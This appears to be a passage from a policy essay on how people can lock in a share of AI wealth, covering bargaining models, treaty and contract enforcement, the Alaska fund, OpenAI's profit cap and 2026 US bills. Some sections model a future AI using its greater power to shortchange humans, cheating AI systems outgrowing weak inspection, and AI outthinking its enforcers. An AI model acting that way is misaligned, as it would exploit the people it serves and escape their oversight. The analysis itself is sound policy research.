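The argument implies that a group has the most to gain from turning its power into rights if it is rarely dangerous, or will be dangerous only once. Suppose an elite pays the poor 30 units in any year when they can threaten it and nothing in other years. If they can threaten it in eight years out of ten, they get 24 units a year on average and may hardly need the vote, but if they can do so in only one year out of ten, they get 3. Displaced workers could be such a group if their leverage peaks during a wave of job losses and then declines for good.

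Voting may give people less influence once governments no longer need their work and taxes. Rights are still likely to last longer than payments, because removing a right usually requires openly changing the law, while a government can let a payment lapse by leaving it out of the budget.

People also need rights against those who bargain for them. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a costly conflict over a settlement that is better for the country if winning would help it stay in office. Suppose a government's supporters get 70% of the country's resources while it is in office and 30% otherwise. With a settlement, the country would have 100 units and the government would have a 50% chance of staying in office, so its supporters would expect 50 units. With a conflict that the government was sure to win, the country would have 80 units and the government would have a 90% chance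 of staying, so its supporters would expect about 53. A government could likewise prefer a small AI dividend that it controls to a larger one that voters would receive whoever was in office.

### Halting a change that could benefit both sides

For people, the equivalent of starting a war early is stopping the development of more capable AI. Mohseni models this choice in two periods. In the first, people and an AI reach an agreement. People can then halt development and keep those terms permanently, or let it continue and bargain again when the AI is more capable, more independent and better able to get its way. They halt whenever they expect the second agreement to give them less than the first.

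Halting can waste a great deal. In his numerical example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100 units of output per unit of resources, and resources also become much more productive in human hands. Suppose the AI gives human welfare a weight of 0.8, where 1 means that it cares about nothing else. The first agreement then gives people all the resources, but in the second period 30% would be enough to keep them equally well off. The AI could use the other 70% and be far better off. If it could promise people their 30%, nobody would lose by continuing. But if it has enough bargaining power by then, it will leave them less, so people who foresee this will choose to halt.

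Mohseni tried many combinations of the AI's later independence and bargaining power. People halted, even though both sides could have gained by continuing, in 65% of the combinations if the AI was indifferent to human welfare, in 86% if it gave human welfare a weight of 0.8, and in none if the weight was at least 0.998. The share rises from 65% to 86% because an AI that cares more is more generous at first, so people have more to lose by going on. Like his other counts, these percentages depend on the values he chose and are not probabilities.

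If the AI can bind itself in the first period, people stop development only when no later division could benefit both sides. The AI therefore has a selfish reason to accept binding terms while people can still stop it. Once they can't, it gains nothing by being bound. As Mohseni warns, a commitment device built then would reflect the AI's greater power, and it would have to constrain an AI that may be able to outthink its enforcers.

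### The worked case with a risk of default

The earlier formula assumed that the counterparty is as likely to honour an agreement signed today as one signed later. To drop that assumption, let k₀ be the chance that it honours an agreement signed today and k₁ the chance that it honours one signed later, and suppose that people get nothing from a broken agreement. Fixing design A now is worth 80k₀. Waiting for full learning is worth

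100k₁(1 − d)(1 − h),

where d is still the share of value lost through delay and h the chance that the bargaining window closes.

Suppose d is 0.2 and h is 0.1. If the counterparty were certain to pay, waiting would be worth 72 and fixing A would be worth 80, so the human side should fix A. Now suppose the counterparty would honour today's agreement with a probability of only 0.5, but better enforcement would raise the probability to 0.8 for a later agreement. Fixing A now is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 57.6. Better enforcement can therefore justify a delay that learning alone would not.

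| Chance that the counterparty honours a later agreement | Value of waiting | Value of fixing A now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 28.8 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 36.0 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 43.2 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 57.6 | 40 |

Distrust alone is not a reason to wait. If the counterparty is equally unreliable at both dates, doubt reduces both values by the same proportion, and fixing A remains the better choice. With these losses from delay, waiting is better only if a later agreement is more than about 1.11 times as likely to hold as one made today. If better enforcement took so long to develop that h rose to 40%, waiting would be worth about 38, less than fixing A now.

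The calculation also assumes that the means of enforcement must exist when the parties sign, though they are needed only once the counterparty is tempted to stop paying. If people can sign now and add the better enforcement in time, the early agreement is worth 0.8 × 80 = 64, more than the 57.6 from waiting. An early agreement could therefore require the counterparty to accept inspections or a new court as soon as they become available. But the counterparty might refuse to comply with this clause for the same reason that it might refuse to pay.

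A broken agreement can still have some value. If the counterparty paid half of what it owed before it stopped, fixing A now would be worth 60 and waiting would be worth 64.8, so the advantage of waiting would shrink from 17.6 to 4.8. But people may have given something up in exchange and may not get it back. They can limit that loss by making concessions in stages, for example by licensing new data centres only after each year's payment has arrived.

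### Means of enforcement between great powers

Forethought considers how two great powers could keep an agreement to share resources with no higher authority to enforce it. Both might grow in proportion, so that each can always retaliate if the other cheats. Suppose each gets 50 units a year while they cooperate. A power that cheats gets 90 this year and 30 a year afterwards, because the other stops cooperating. If each year of delay cuts a unit's value by 10%, cooperating is worth 500 units today and cheating is worth 360. But if cheating lets one power take all 100 units a year for good, it is worth 1,000, and the threat of losing future cooperation no longer deters it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who might live as neighbours for a long time, but neither of whom could retaliate after a fatal shot in the back.

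Balanced growth therefore requires that no single move be decisive and that each side can see what the other is building. Forethought compares it with the treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, which relied on satellites and inspections to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences too, so that both countries would remain vulnerable and neither could safely attack. A rival could probably hide an advance in AI more easily than a missile silo. Balanced growth also suits two powers of similar size better than a public facing an AI company, because the public has nothing that grows with the company unless it already owns shares or controls something the company needs.

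A more modest approach is to renegotiate in stages. A first agreement could cover only the resources that will be useful within about 20 years and commit the parties to talk again near the end of that period. This limits the damage from a bad agreement. But each later agreement will reflect the balance of power at the time. Forethought points out that parties who know this may race for a stronger position before the first agreement expires, which could undo that agreement as well. The human side should be especially wary of short agreements, since it expects to be the weaker party at each renewal.

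Each side could bind itself by putting an AI system in charge of retaliation and designing it to respond even when a human leader would prefer to let the matter go. Such a system could match its response to the offence, unlike the Cold War "Dead Hand", which was meant to launch nuclear missiles automatically. This could help the weaker side. In Fearon's model, a declining state that could bind itself to fight later instead of giving in would keep its bargaining power and have no need to attack first. A system could also punish the party that built it, for instance by disabling that party's data centres if the party stopped paying. The other side would have to verify that the system would do this, which would require seeing inside a rival's most sensitive machinery.

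The most ambitious proposal is a joint enforcer, such as an impartial military force that both powers build and AI systems control. In the past, any force strong enough to police great powers would have been worth capturing. Forethought suggests that jointly designed AI systems might be easier to verify and harder to corrupt. The powers could also merge some of their functions and come to depend on each other, as the members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. It adds that leaders may find the best methods too strange to trust.

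Mohseni is more sceptical because, as with property law, people would depend on whoever enforces the terms, which here would be an AI. Laws that let AI systems own property and make contracts may support trade as long as both sides gain from it, but those gains disappear when AI no longer depends on people.

When many AI companies or systems compete, enforcement also has to remove the advantage of cheating. In Mohseni's model, those that keep more resources grow faster, so cheats spread unless the average penalty is at least as large as what honest systems give up. If honouring the entitlement takes a fifth of a system's resources and a cheat loses half of its resources when caught, inspectors must catch at least 40% of cheats. The inspectors should not come from the systems they inspect. Suppose AI systems inspect one another and catch 80% of cheats when nearly all systems are honest, but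 a smaller share as cheating spreads. In the model, honest systems then prevail only while cheats control less than half of all resources.

### What contract law can add

Most people who hold an entitlement will rely on courts. The legal tools O'Keefe surveys could help courts apply an agreement in circumstances nobody foresaw.

The simplest is an option contract, in which one side pays to keep an offer open. In his example, a buyer pays $100 so that the seller cannot withdraw an offer to sell land for $5,000 for the next thirty days. In the worked case, people could fix A today with an option to exchange it for B once they knew which design suited them. If the counterparty honoured the whole contract with a probability of 0.5, it would be worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, less the cost of the option, compared with 40 for A alone. But an option covers only terms already written, so it would not help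 if neither A nor B suited them.

The law also excuses people from some promises after a drastic change. A shipping company does not have to sail to a port if a civil war unexpectedly breaks out and rebels threaten to sink all ships bound for it. But in another of O'Keefe's examples, a company has to deliver a cargo at the agreed price even though the closure of the Suez Canal has lengthened the voyage from 10,000 to 13,000 miles. Changes in the market are usually no excuse either. These doctrines could hurt the human side, because a counterparty might claim that it no longer owed humans anything, since the AI-run economy was so unlike anything the parties had imagined.

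People can reduce that risk by stating in the contract who bears the loss from a dramatic change. O'Keefe cites an economic argument that the loss should fall on whoever can better prevent the event or insure against it. For an entitlement, that would usually be an AI company rather than a household. Treaty law has a similar doctrine for fundamental changes of circumstances, but O'Keefe reports that no party has ever invoked it successfully in court. A government that signed a treaty on sharing AI wealth would therefore find it hard to get out of its obligations through legal argument, though it might stop complying anyway.

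Parties can also use broad standards instead of precise rules. If AI systems recorded no profits, an arbitrator could still apply a standard such as "a fair share of what the systems produce", but not a rule promising a tenth of all profits. However, a powerful counterparty may exploit the standard's vagueness, especially if it can influence the choice of arbitrator. Precise terms make a breach easier to recognise, and people who expect to depend on public outrage to enforce the agreement may need that more than flexibility. None of these tools can compel a party that has become stronger than the court. They are most useful while courts still have power over the counterparty and the main difficulty is working out what it owes.

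### Four agreements after circumstances changed

Some existing agreements resemble an early entitlement because people settled the terms before they knew what those terms would be worth. The four below can't show how often such agreements last, because they are hand-picked and nobody has counted the agreements that collapsed early or that no one signed. In all four, each side still needed the other to some extent. But each can show that a particular protection held or failed at least once, and for each we can ask who could have prevented the change.

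Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Article IV leaves existing territorial claims as they were and forbids new ones while the treaty is in force, and other articles ban military bases and nuclear explosions. The governments did not know what minerals lay under the ice or who would prevail in the disputes over territory. China and India, which had no part in the negotiations, have since become much more powerful. Both joined in 1983 and later gained full voting rights under the existing terms. Since 1991, any voting government has been able to call a conference to review the treaty, and none has done so.

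The Antarctic Treaty's main terms have survived, and its members have tightened them. In 1988, governments negotiated a convention that would have permitted some mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. In 1991, the treaty's members signed a protocol that bans mining. From 2048, any voting government can call for a review of the ban. But members have given up little by keeping the treaty. Mining in Antarctica would be so difficult that nobody has yet lost a large profit by obeying the ban, and no country had to renounce its territorial claim. An entitlement to a large part of AI profits would give the parties much more reason to break their agreement.

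The seabed-mining rules came under that kind of strain before any mining had begun. Part XI of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention declared the minerals of the deep seabed to be the common heritage of mankind. It set up an International Seabed Authority with its own mining company. It also limited production and required private miners to transfer technology to that company and to developing countries. At the time, nobody knew when mining would become profitable. Developing countries had enough votes to pass these rules, but industrial countries had the technology and money needed for mining. The United States, the United Kingdom and West Germany refused to sign.

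In 1994, when the convention was about to enter into force without the industrial countries, governments negotiated a new agreement. It removed the compulsory transfer of technology and the production limits, and it freed governments from having to fund the Authority's company. It kept the principle of common heritage, the Authority, and the Authority's right to reserve some sites for developing countries. So the agreement dropped the rules that would have cost the industrial countries most. It also cancelled a conference, planned in 1982, to review the system after fifteen years of mining.

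Even the revised rules depend on the consent of powerful countries. The United States never ratified the convention. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed-mining permits under a 1980 American law, including permits for areas outside any country's jurisdiction. The Metals Company applied for one within days. The Authority's secretary-general objected that no state may exploit those areas on its own. In January 2026, the American agency responsible for the permits merged two steps of the process to speed it up. If such mining goes ahead, other countries may get nothing from those sites, despite the principle of common heritage.

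Alaska's case is closer to an entitlement, because the state pays cash to its residents. In 1976, before anyone knew how much oil money would arrive or how long it would last, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. The government may use the principal only for investments that produce income. The amendment does not provide for a dividend, and the income goes into the state's general fund unless a law provides otherwise. The legislature created the dividend by ordinary statute, and the state paid the first one, of $1,000, in 1982.

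When oil revenue fell, the state needed money, and the fund's income was the obvious source. In 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017 because the legislature has to approve the dividend each year, like other spending. The principal is still there, and changing its protection would take two thirds of each house of the legislature and a vote of the people. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, worth less than a third of the first one after inflation. The dividend may have survived because many Alaskan voters care about it, but their votes did not stop it from shrinking.

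An Alaskan who wanted a guaranteed income would therefore have done better to ask for constitutional protection of the payment as well. But a fixed dividend could have forced deeper cuts in schools or higher taxes when oil revenue fell. The case supports protecting the essential part of an entitlement from annual budget decisions, but it doesn't show that every part should be protected this way.

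OpenAI's profit cap was a promise about how AI wealth would be distributed. In 2019, OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, created a company to raise money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose mission was to benefit humanity. Nobody knew then whether the company would earn that much. It later became one of the most valuable private companies in the world and needed far more capital, so investors gained influence over its terms. In 2025, OpenAI said that the cap had made sense when it seemed that one company might dominate AI, but not now that there were many AI companies. It completed a restructuring that October, and investors now hold ordinary shares without a cap on returns.

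The nonprofit kept formal control and received about 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that the investors' capped claims added up to 1,000 units. If the company were worth 800, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap but 208 from a 26% stake. If the company were worth 10,000, the nonprofit would get 9,000 under the cap but only 2,600 from the stake, leaving aside the right to more shares. The change may well have made the nonprofit better off unless the company becomes extremely valuable, but it took away most of the public's insurance for that case, which the cap was mainly meant to provide.

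The public had no right to enforce the cap in court. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had power over the nonprofit, and OpenAI dropped an earlier plan to end the nonprofit's control after talking to them. But they let the company remove the cap, which was the term that would have paid out in an extreme success.

A unilateral pledge is even easier to withdraw. Anthropic had promised to pause developing its models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in a new version of its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A promise to pause is not an entitlement, because nobody receives anything under it, but a company that promises to share its profits may face the same competitive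 pressure if its rivals don't share theirs. People who want the money should therefore make sure that the company cannot change the terms without their consent.

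## Applying the test to proposals for sharing AI wealth

People who want a share of AI wealth can ask companies to promise part of any extreme profits, or ask the government to take stakes in AI companies now. They can also wait for large job losses and then demand cash support, or put off every decision until the economic effects are clearer. The most concrete versions of all four come from the United States, where Congress had passed none of the bills below by late October 2026.

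### What is on offer

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and other researchers proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise to give part of their profits to the common good if those profits became enormous. Signing costs a company little today, because most companies will never earn that much. The closest offers in late 2026 involve shares instead of profits. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and SiliconANGLE (2026) described a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to the government, which would use them to finance an investment vehicle for the public. The White House had released no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

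Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is the most detailed plan for public ownership. It would give the public half of each company through new shares, so a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a public fund. The bill covers data centres, AI chips, large models and advanced robots, and gives companies with other businesses 90 days to separate them. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives the bill virtually no chance of passing.

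President Trump has discussed stakes that companies would offer voluntarily, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). His administration has already acquired shares in 41 companies in various industries without congressional approval, according to Cato Institute research reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Owning those shares does not oblige the government to pay citizens anything.

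The newest bill on cash support is Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which he and three other Democrats introduced on October 23. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with at most 26 weeks now. The bill would also set national minimum standards and cover more kinds of workers.

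Other bills would raise money from AI itself. In August, Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced a bill to tax tokens, the units in which companies measure AI use. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), his office presents the bill as protection against mass unemployment. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the revenue would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Senator Mark Kelly would instead tax the profits of big technology companies to support and train people who lose their jobs, according to World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*.

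These bills would all set terms before mass job losses. No bill proposes waiting for the losses, because waiting requires no legislation.

Deliberate delay needs no law either, but some bills would help people learn while they wait. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and work in the year to March 2026, mostly about better data and training. One is the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced and the Democrat John Hickenlooper supports. It would require employers announcing mass layoffs to say whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate the percentage of jobs lost to it, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*. The bill would also order a study of how to design an aid programme for affected workers.

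### Five questions

The table compares the four approaches, with Sanders's bill as the example of public stakes. It assumes that Congress passes no new cash support until many people have lost their jobs.

| Question | Windfall Clause | Public stakes now | Cash support passed after job losses | Deliberate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would people lose if the design proved wrong? | Little, unless they gave something up for the promise | Some private investment, and anything they gave up for the shares | Little, because Congress could fit the law to the losses | Nothing at first |
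| What could they learn that would change it? | Whether a few companies earn extreme profits | Whether AI companies, their customers or others keep the gains | How many people lose work, and for how long | Which of the other approaches they need |
| Is supporters' leverage rising or falling? | Falling as the companies grow richer | Political interest is rising, but so is the companies' wealth | Probably rising with job losses, then falling | They need little, because Congress delays by default |
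| What would remain if the window closed? | A promise | Shares, but no guaranteed payment | Existing benefits only | Data |
| Who could enforce it? | Whoever the contract names, in court | The fund as a shareholder, but only Congress could order payments | Claimants, as long as the law stands | Nobody, because nobody owes anything |

No approach does well on every question. With delay or late cash support, people lose little if the design is bad, but they are left with almost nothing new if the window closes. Public stakes would leave them with the most in that case, but people could also lose more by choosing the wrong stakes.

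### Promises by companies

A Windfall Clause can raise nothing even if every company keeps its word. Suppose each company promises a fifth of any yearly profit above 1,000 units. One company that earns 9,000 would owe 1,600, but ten companies that earn 900 each would owe nothing, even though their total profit is the same. The clause is therefore useful mainly as insurance against one company becoming extremely rich.

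Huang and Manning object in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that such schemes act too late, because by the time the money is due, the companies may be powerful enough to avoid paying and citizens too weak to insist. This is a good argument about enforcement, but it is less fair to the clause's timing, since companies would sign before any of them knew it had won, while they still had a selfish reason to agree. The clause still needs someone who can make the winner pay. OpenAI's removal of its profit cap shows how easily a company can escape a commitment when nobody has the power to enforce it.

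In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Hall doubts that voluntary offers can settle the matter, even if companies honour them. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, a tax on robots and a 32-hour week without loss of pay. Anthropic has suggested sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing and help for workers who lose their jobs to automation. Hall compares these plans to a settlement offer in a negotiation that has not begun. The public may accept the offer and ask for more, or reject it because it comes from the companies causing the disruption.

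Hall argues that the people affected have usually had to fight for lasting social contracts. Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from strikes and more radical political movements. Britain's welfare state followed wartime mobilisation, when the country had needed nearly everyone. He expects people who lose their jobs to AI to demand far more than the companies now propose, including bans on AI in some industries and a right for workers to refuse automation.

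He is probably right that no company can end the argument by making an offer. But people can accept an offer as a minimum and still ask for more, provided they sign nothing that prevents it. His examples also come from times when employers and governments needed the people making demands. If people organise only after they are no longer needed, they may get less than the companies once offered.

Hall himself suggests a compromise in which companies commit now to share profits and compensate people for lost jobs if measured unemployment reaches an agreed level. A Windfall Clause pays when a company becomes extremely rich, so only Hall's version would help if a thousand moderately profitable companies replaced their staff. If one company made a fortune while most people kept their jobs, only the Windfall Clause would pay. People who don't know which will happen have reason to ask for both commitments.

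### Ownership before the gains arrive

Huang and Manning would spread ownership before AI makes its owners too powerful to tax. They think people who depend on payments are vulnerable to cuts, while people who own productive assets can earn their own income and keep some political influence. Huang works at Anthropic, but the essay is unflattering to companies that promise to share later.

In their examples, governments acted before private owners had all the gains. Norway asserted its rights over North Sea oil when companies found it, and now taxes oil at 78%. The US GI Bill of 1944 gave war veterans access to education, housing and business loans. Congress passed it before the war ended, so it is a partial exception to Hall's claim that Americans make no major economic policy in advance. But veterans had great political influence, and the economy they returned to needed their work.

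That last point weakens part of Huang and Manning's programme. They want to invest in skills as well as capital, but skills may earn little in an economy where AI does most productive work. Shares could still pay a dividend. Their proposed allowance of computing power falls between the two, because its value depends on what people can do with it.

They also explain how a government could obtain shares while companies still need something from it. A trucking company, for example, might hand over shares in return for permission to run driverless trucks, and the drivers it replaces could receive some of those shares. If the government granted permission first, it would have to rely on taxing the company afterwards.

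### The wrong assets at high prices

Critics reply that a government acting early may buy the wrong companies at the top of the market. The Congressional Research Service notes that American share prices were historically high in August 2026. It points to the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom of the 1990s, when heavy investment in useful technologies ended in market falls. Railways changed the economy, but people who bought railway shares at the peak still lost money.

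Senator Mike Rounds worries that the government could tie itself to one or two companies and then see a better one appear (Chalfant, 2026, in *Debatable*). Norway's fund limits this risk by holding at most 10% of any listed company, as TAG24 points out, while Sanders would take half.

The objection about price is much weaker when a government doesn't pay for its shares. Bernie Sanders's Senate office replies that if the companies lose value, they will bear the losses rather than the government. If the fund fell from $7 trillion to $1 trillion, the expected yearly payment would fall from about $1,000 to about $150. People would be disappointed, and badly hurt if they had come to rely on the money, but nobody would owe anything, whereas a government that had borrowed $7 trillion to buy the shares would also have the debt.

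The government's stake in the chip maker Intel shows how far share prices can move. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that an investment of $8.9 billion rose to as much as $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion. A dividend set as a fixed share of the stake's value would have fallen by a third from its peak. The government still had more than four times what it paid, but one lucky purchase is poor evidence that the next will do as well.

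Sanders's bill also partly answers Rounds. It applies to every company whose AI sales pass its threshold, including companies not yet founded, so the government does not have to guess which will succeed. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* criticises the bill for probably reaching beyond the industry's leading firms. Whatever its effect on competition, that breadth protects the public against backing the wrong companies.

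The fund does not protect the public if the gains go to companies that only use AI. An insurer might replace most of its staff with cheap AI and keep the savings, and the fund would own none of the insurer. Customers might also receive the gains through lower prices, or landowners through higher rents. In these cases, design B from the worked case, a share of all tax revenue, would suit people better than shares in AI companies.

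The shares aren't quite free either, because under the bill a company that issues more shares later must give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company is worth 100, and the fund and private shareholders own half each. A data centre would cost 60 and add 100 to the company's value. If the company sells new shares to raise the 60, the buyers will want 30% of the company, which will then be worth 200. The fund gets another 30% without paying. That leaves 40% for the original shares, worth 80. The private shareholders' half of that is worth 40, down from 50, so they would reject the data centre even though it adds 40 more than it costs.

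If the company borrowed the 60 instead, its shares would be worth 140 and the private shareholders' half would rise to 70. The rule would therefore do the most harm when companies have to sell shares because they lack profits or credit. TAG24 describes OpenAI and Anthropic as loss-making companies under pressure to raise enormous sums. Congress could reduce the problem by having the fund pay for its part of each new issue, though the public would then share the risk of a bad investment.

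The warrants that Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress, proposes in his Citizens Union article avoid most of the price risk. If the companies do worse than expected, the government doesn't use its right to buy shares. But the warrants would also pay nothing if AI companies did moderately well while many people lost their jobs, so they are a poor substitute for a regular income.

### Who controls the shares and the income

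Owning the right shares helps people only if the income reaches them. Congress would have to appropriate the money for the dividend that Sanders expects and decide how to distribute it. Until it did, no citizen could sue for a dividend. The bill would settle who owns the shares but leave the payment undecided, and the payment is what shrank in Alaska. A guaranteed minimum payment would bring the plan closer to an entitlement.

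Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals by how much control citizens would have over the capital itself. With a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, citizens influence companies only through the politicians they elect. A state fund can also vote as a shareholder, and it receives dividends even if a company moves abroad. Citizens who own shares directly can vote and collect dividends without going through the state.

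The most extreme proposal is for citizens to own machines fitted with shutdown switches. This would replace the power to strike, which people lose when nobody needs their work. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the idea sounds cartoonish and that doing it badly would be immensely risky. But it shows how little a share certificate may be worth to someone who can't make a company respect it.

The White House faces a milder version of the same choice. According to TAG24, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to put AI shares into investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a state fund. Individual accounts are harder for a later government to redirect, but a fund can vote millions of people's shares together, which would be hard for them to arrange themselves. A fund also prevents people from selling too early, as many Russians did with their vouchers, though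 the government could ban early sales from individual accounts too.

Trammell and Ho also consider that control may matter less than it seems. Rich countries make large payments to the elderly and disabled, whose labour employers value little, and such payments need not end. People who receive cash can also buy shares if they want them. But today's pensions come from economies in which most voters work and expect to grow old, so they are weaker evidence about an economy that needs hardly anyone's work.

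State control is risky too, because a government that owned part of an AI company would have a reason to help it grow. Axios calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Senator Angus King, whom Chalfant quotes, asks whether a government would pass a regulation that reduced the profits of a company it partly owned. If it would not, people could gain a dividend but lose some of their power to regulate AI.

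To prevent this, the bill instructs the fund's directors to promote worker welfare and public safety, even at the expense of profit. Members of Congress would still have to choose between stricter rules and a larger dividend. A president could also misuse the shares. The Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes a former official who thinks a future president could use the government's existing stakes as leverage over the industry. Sanders's bill offers some protection because a president could remove the fund's commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

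### Laws that wait for job losses

Legislating after the losses has advantages. Congress would know who needed help, and voters might be angry enough to demand a lot. But Hall warns that politicians in a crisis use whatever ideas are at hand, including bad ones. People who lost their jobs in the first wave would also have to live on existing benefits while Congress debated.

A law that Congress passes now and that starts paying when conditions worsen avoids much of this problem. Its supporters need enough leverage to pass it today but don't have to win again during the crisis, unless opponents try to repeal it. The law also costs little if the job losses never come. Its weak point is the trigger, because payments tied to the wrong statistic may never start.

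Wyden's figure of 8.5% shows the difficulty. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. Suppose 100 people work or look for work, and 5 of them are unemployed. If 5 more lose their jobs and keep looking, the rate rises to 10%. If 2 of those 5 give up looking instead, 8 out of 98 are unemployed. The rate is then 8.2%, so the longer benefits would not start even though the same number of people had lost their jobs.

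Economists in the survey that Hall reports expect unemployment to stay low even if AI advances rapidly, but in that case their forecasts for the share of people working or looking for work in 2050 range from about 45% to 65%. If they are right, a trigger of 8.5% unemployment might never be reached, even in the economy its supporters fear. Bores's proposed dividend would also start after a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, a squeeze on wages in affected industries, or rapid productivity growth without matching job growth.

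Unemployment benefit replaces only part of a worker's former wage, and under Wyden's bill it would still end after a year. That suits a recession, after which most people find work again, but in an AI-run economy it would only postpone the loss of income. By the test used here, the bill is still worth passing, because it would do little harm if AI destroyed few jobs and would not stop people from asking for more, but it is not a substitute for a lasting share of AI wealth.

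### Measuring first

People who favour delay can point to the Congressional Research Service, which found no evidence by July 2026 of widespread disruption to jobs because of AI. That month, experts told a Senate subcommittee that AI might mainly change what people do at work rather than cause mass unemployment (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). Senator Mark Warner expects AI to create new kinds of jobs in the long run but says there is no good data on the transition, according to World Journal.

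The better data from the PREPARE Act would help Congress design cash support, but it would help less in choosing between giving people company shares and giving them a portion of tax revenue. Layoff notices could show that AI had replaced 50,000 clerks, but not whether the savings went to an AI company, the clerks' employer or its customers. The notices would also arrive after the clerks had lost most of their leverage.

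A little-noticed part of Sanders's bill would be more useful for that choice. It would require businesses that buy a lot of AI services, chips or robots to report how much they spent and which companies they bought from. The reports would show which suppliers received the money, but not how much the buyers gained. Congress could pass this requirement without taking any shares.

Measurement can proceed alongside the other approaches, but it could become a reason to do nothing else. World Journal reports that a bill by Warner and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, which would make companies report more fully on AI-related layoffs, has stalled despite support from both parties. If Congress struggles to pass a reporting law, it may not act promptly on the reports. Supporters of delay should at least say which finding would end the delay, and set a date by which they will decide even if the evidence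 is still unclear.

### What would reverse the case for early stakes

On these five questions, a stake taken now is the best candidate for fixing early if people give up nothing for it. In the worked case, much depends on that condition. Taking the shares now (design A) is worth 80, while waiting for full learning is worth 72 if delay reduces the value by a tenth and the bargaining window has a 20% chance of closing. The human side should therefore take the shares.

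Now suppose the companies will hand over shares only if the government promises never to tax the gains from AI. If profits pile up in those companies, assume the promise costs people nothing, because the shares already bring them the money. If the gains spread widely, the promise costs people c, the value of the tax they can no longer collect. Taking the shares now is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (50 − c) = 80 − 0.4c.

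The value of waiting stays at 72, because people who wait make the promise only if they learn that shares suit them. Waiting is better if c is above 20. If c is 50, the shares are worth 60, and the human side should take them only if the chance that the window closes is above one third.

Sanders's bill contains no such promise, but it has almost no chance of becoming law. The voluntary stakes under discussion are easier to obtain, but the companies may want lower taxes or lighter regulation in return. A government considering such an offer should estimate what those concessions would cost if the economy developed in a way that left the shares worth little.
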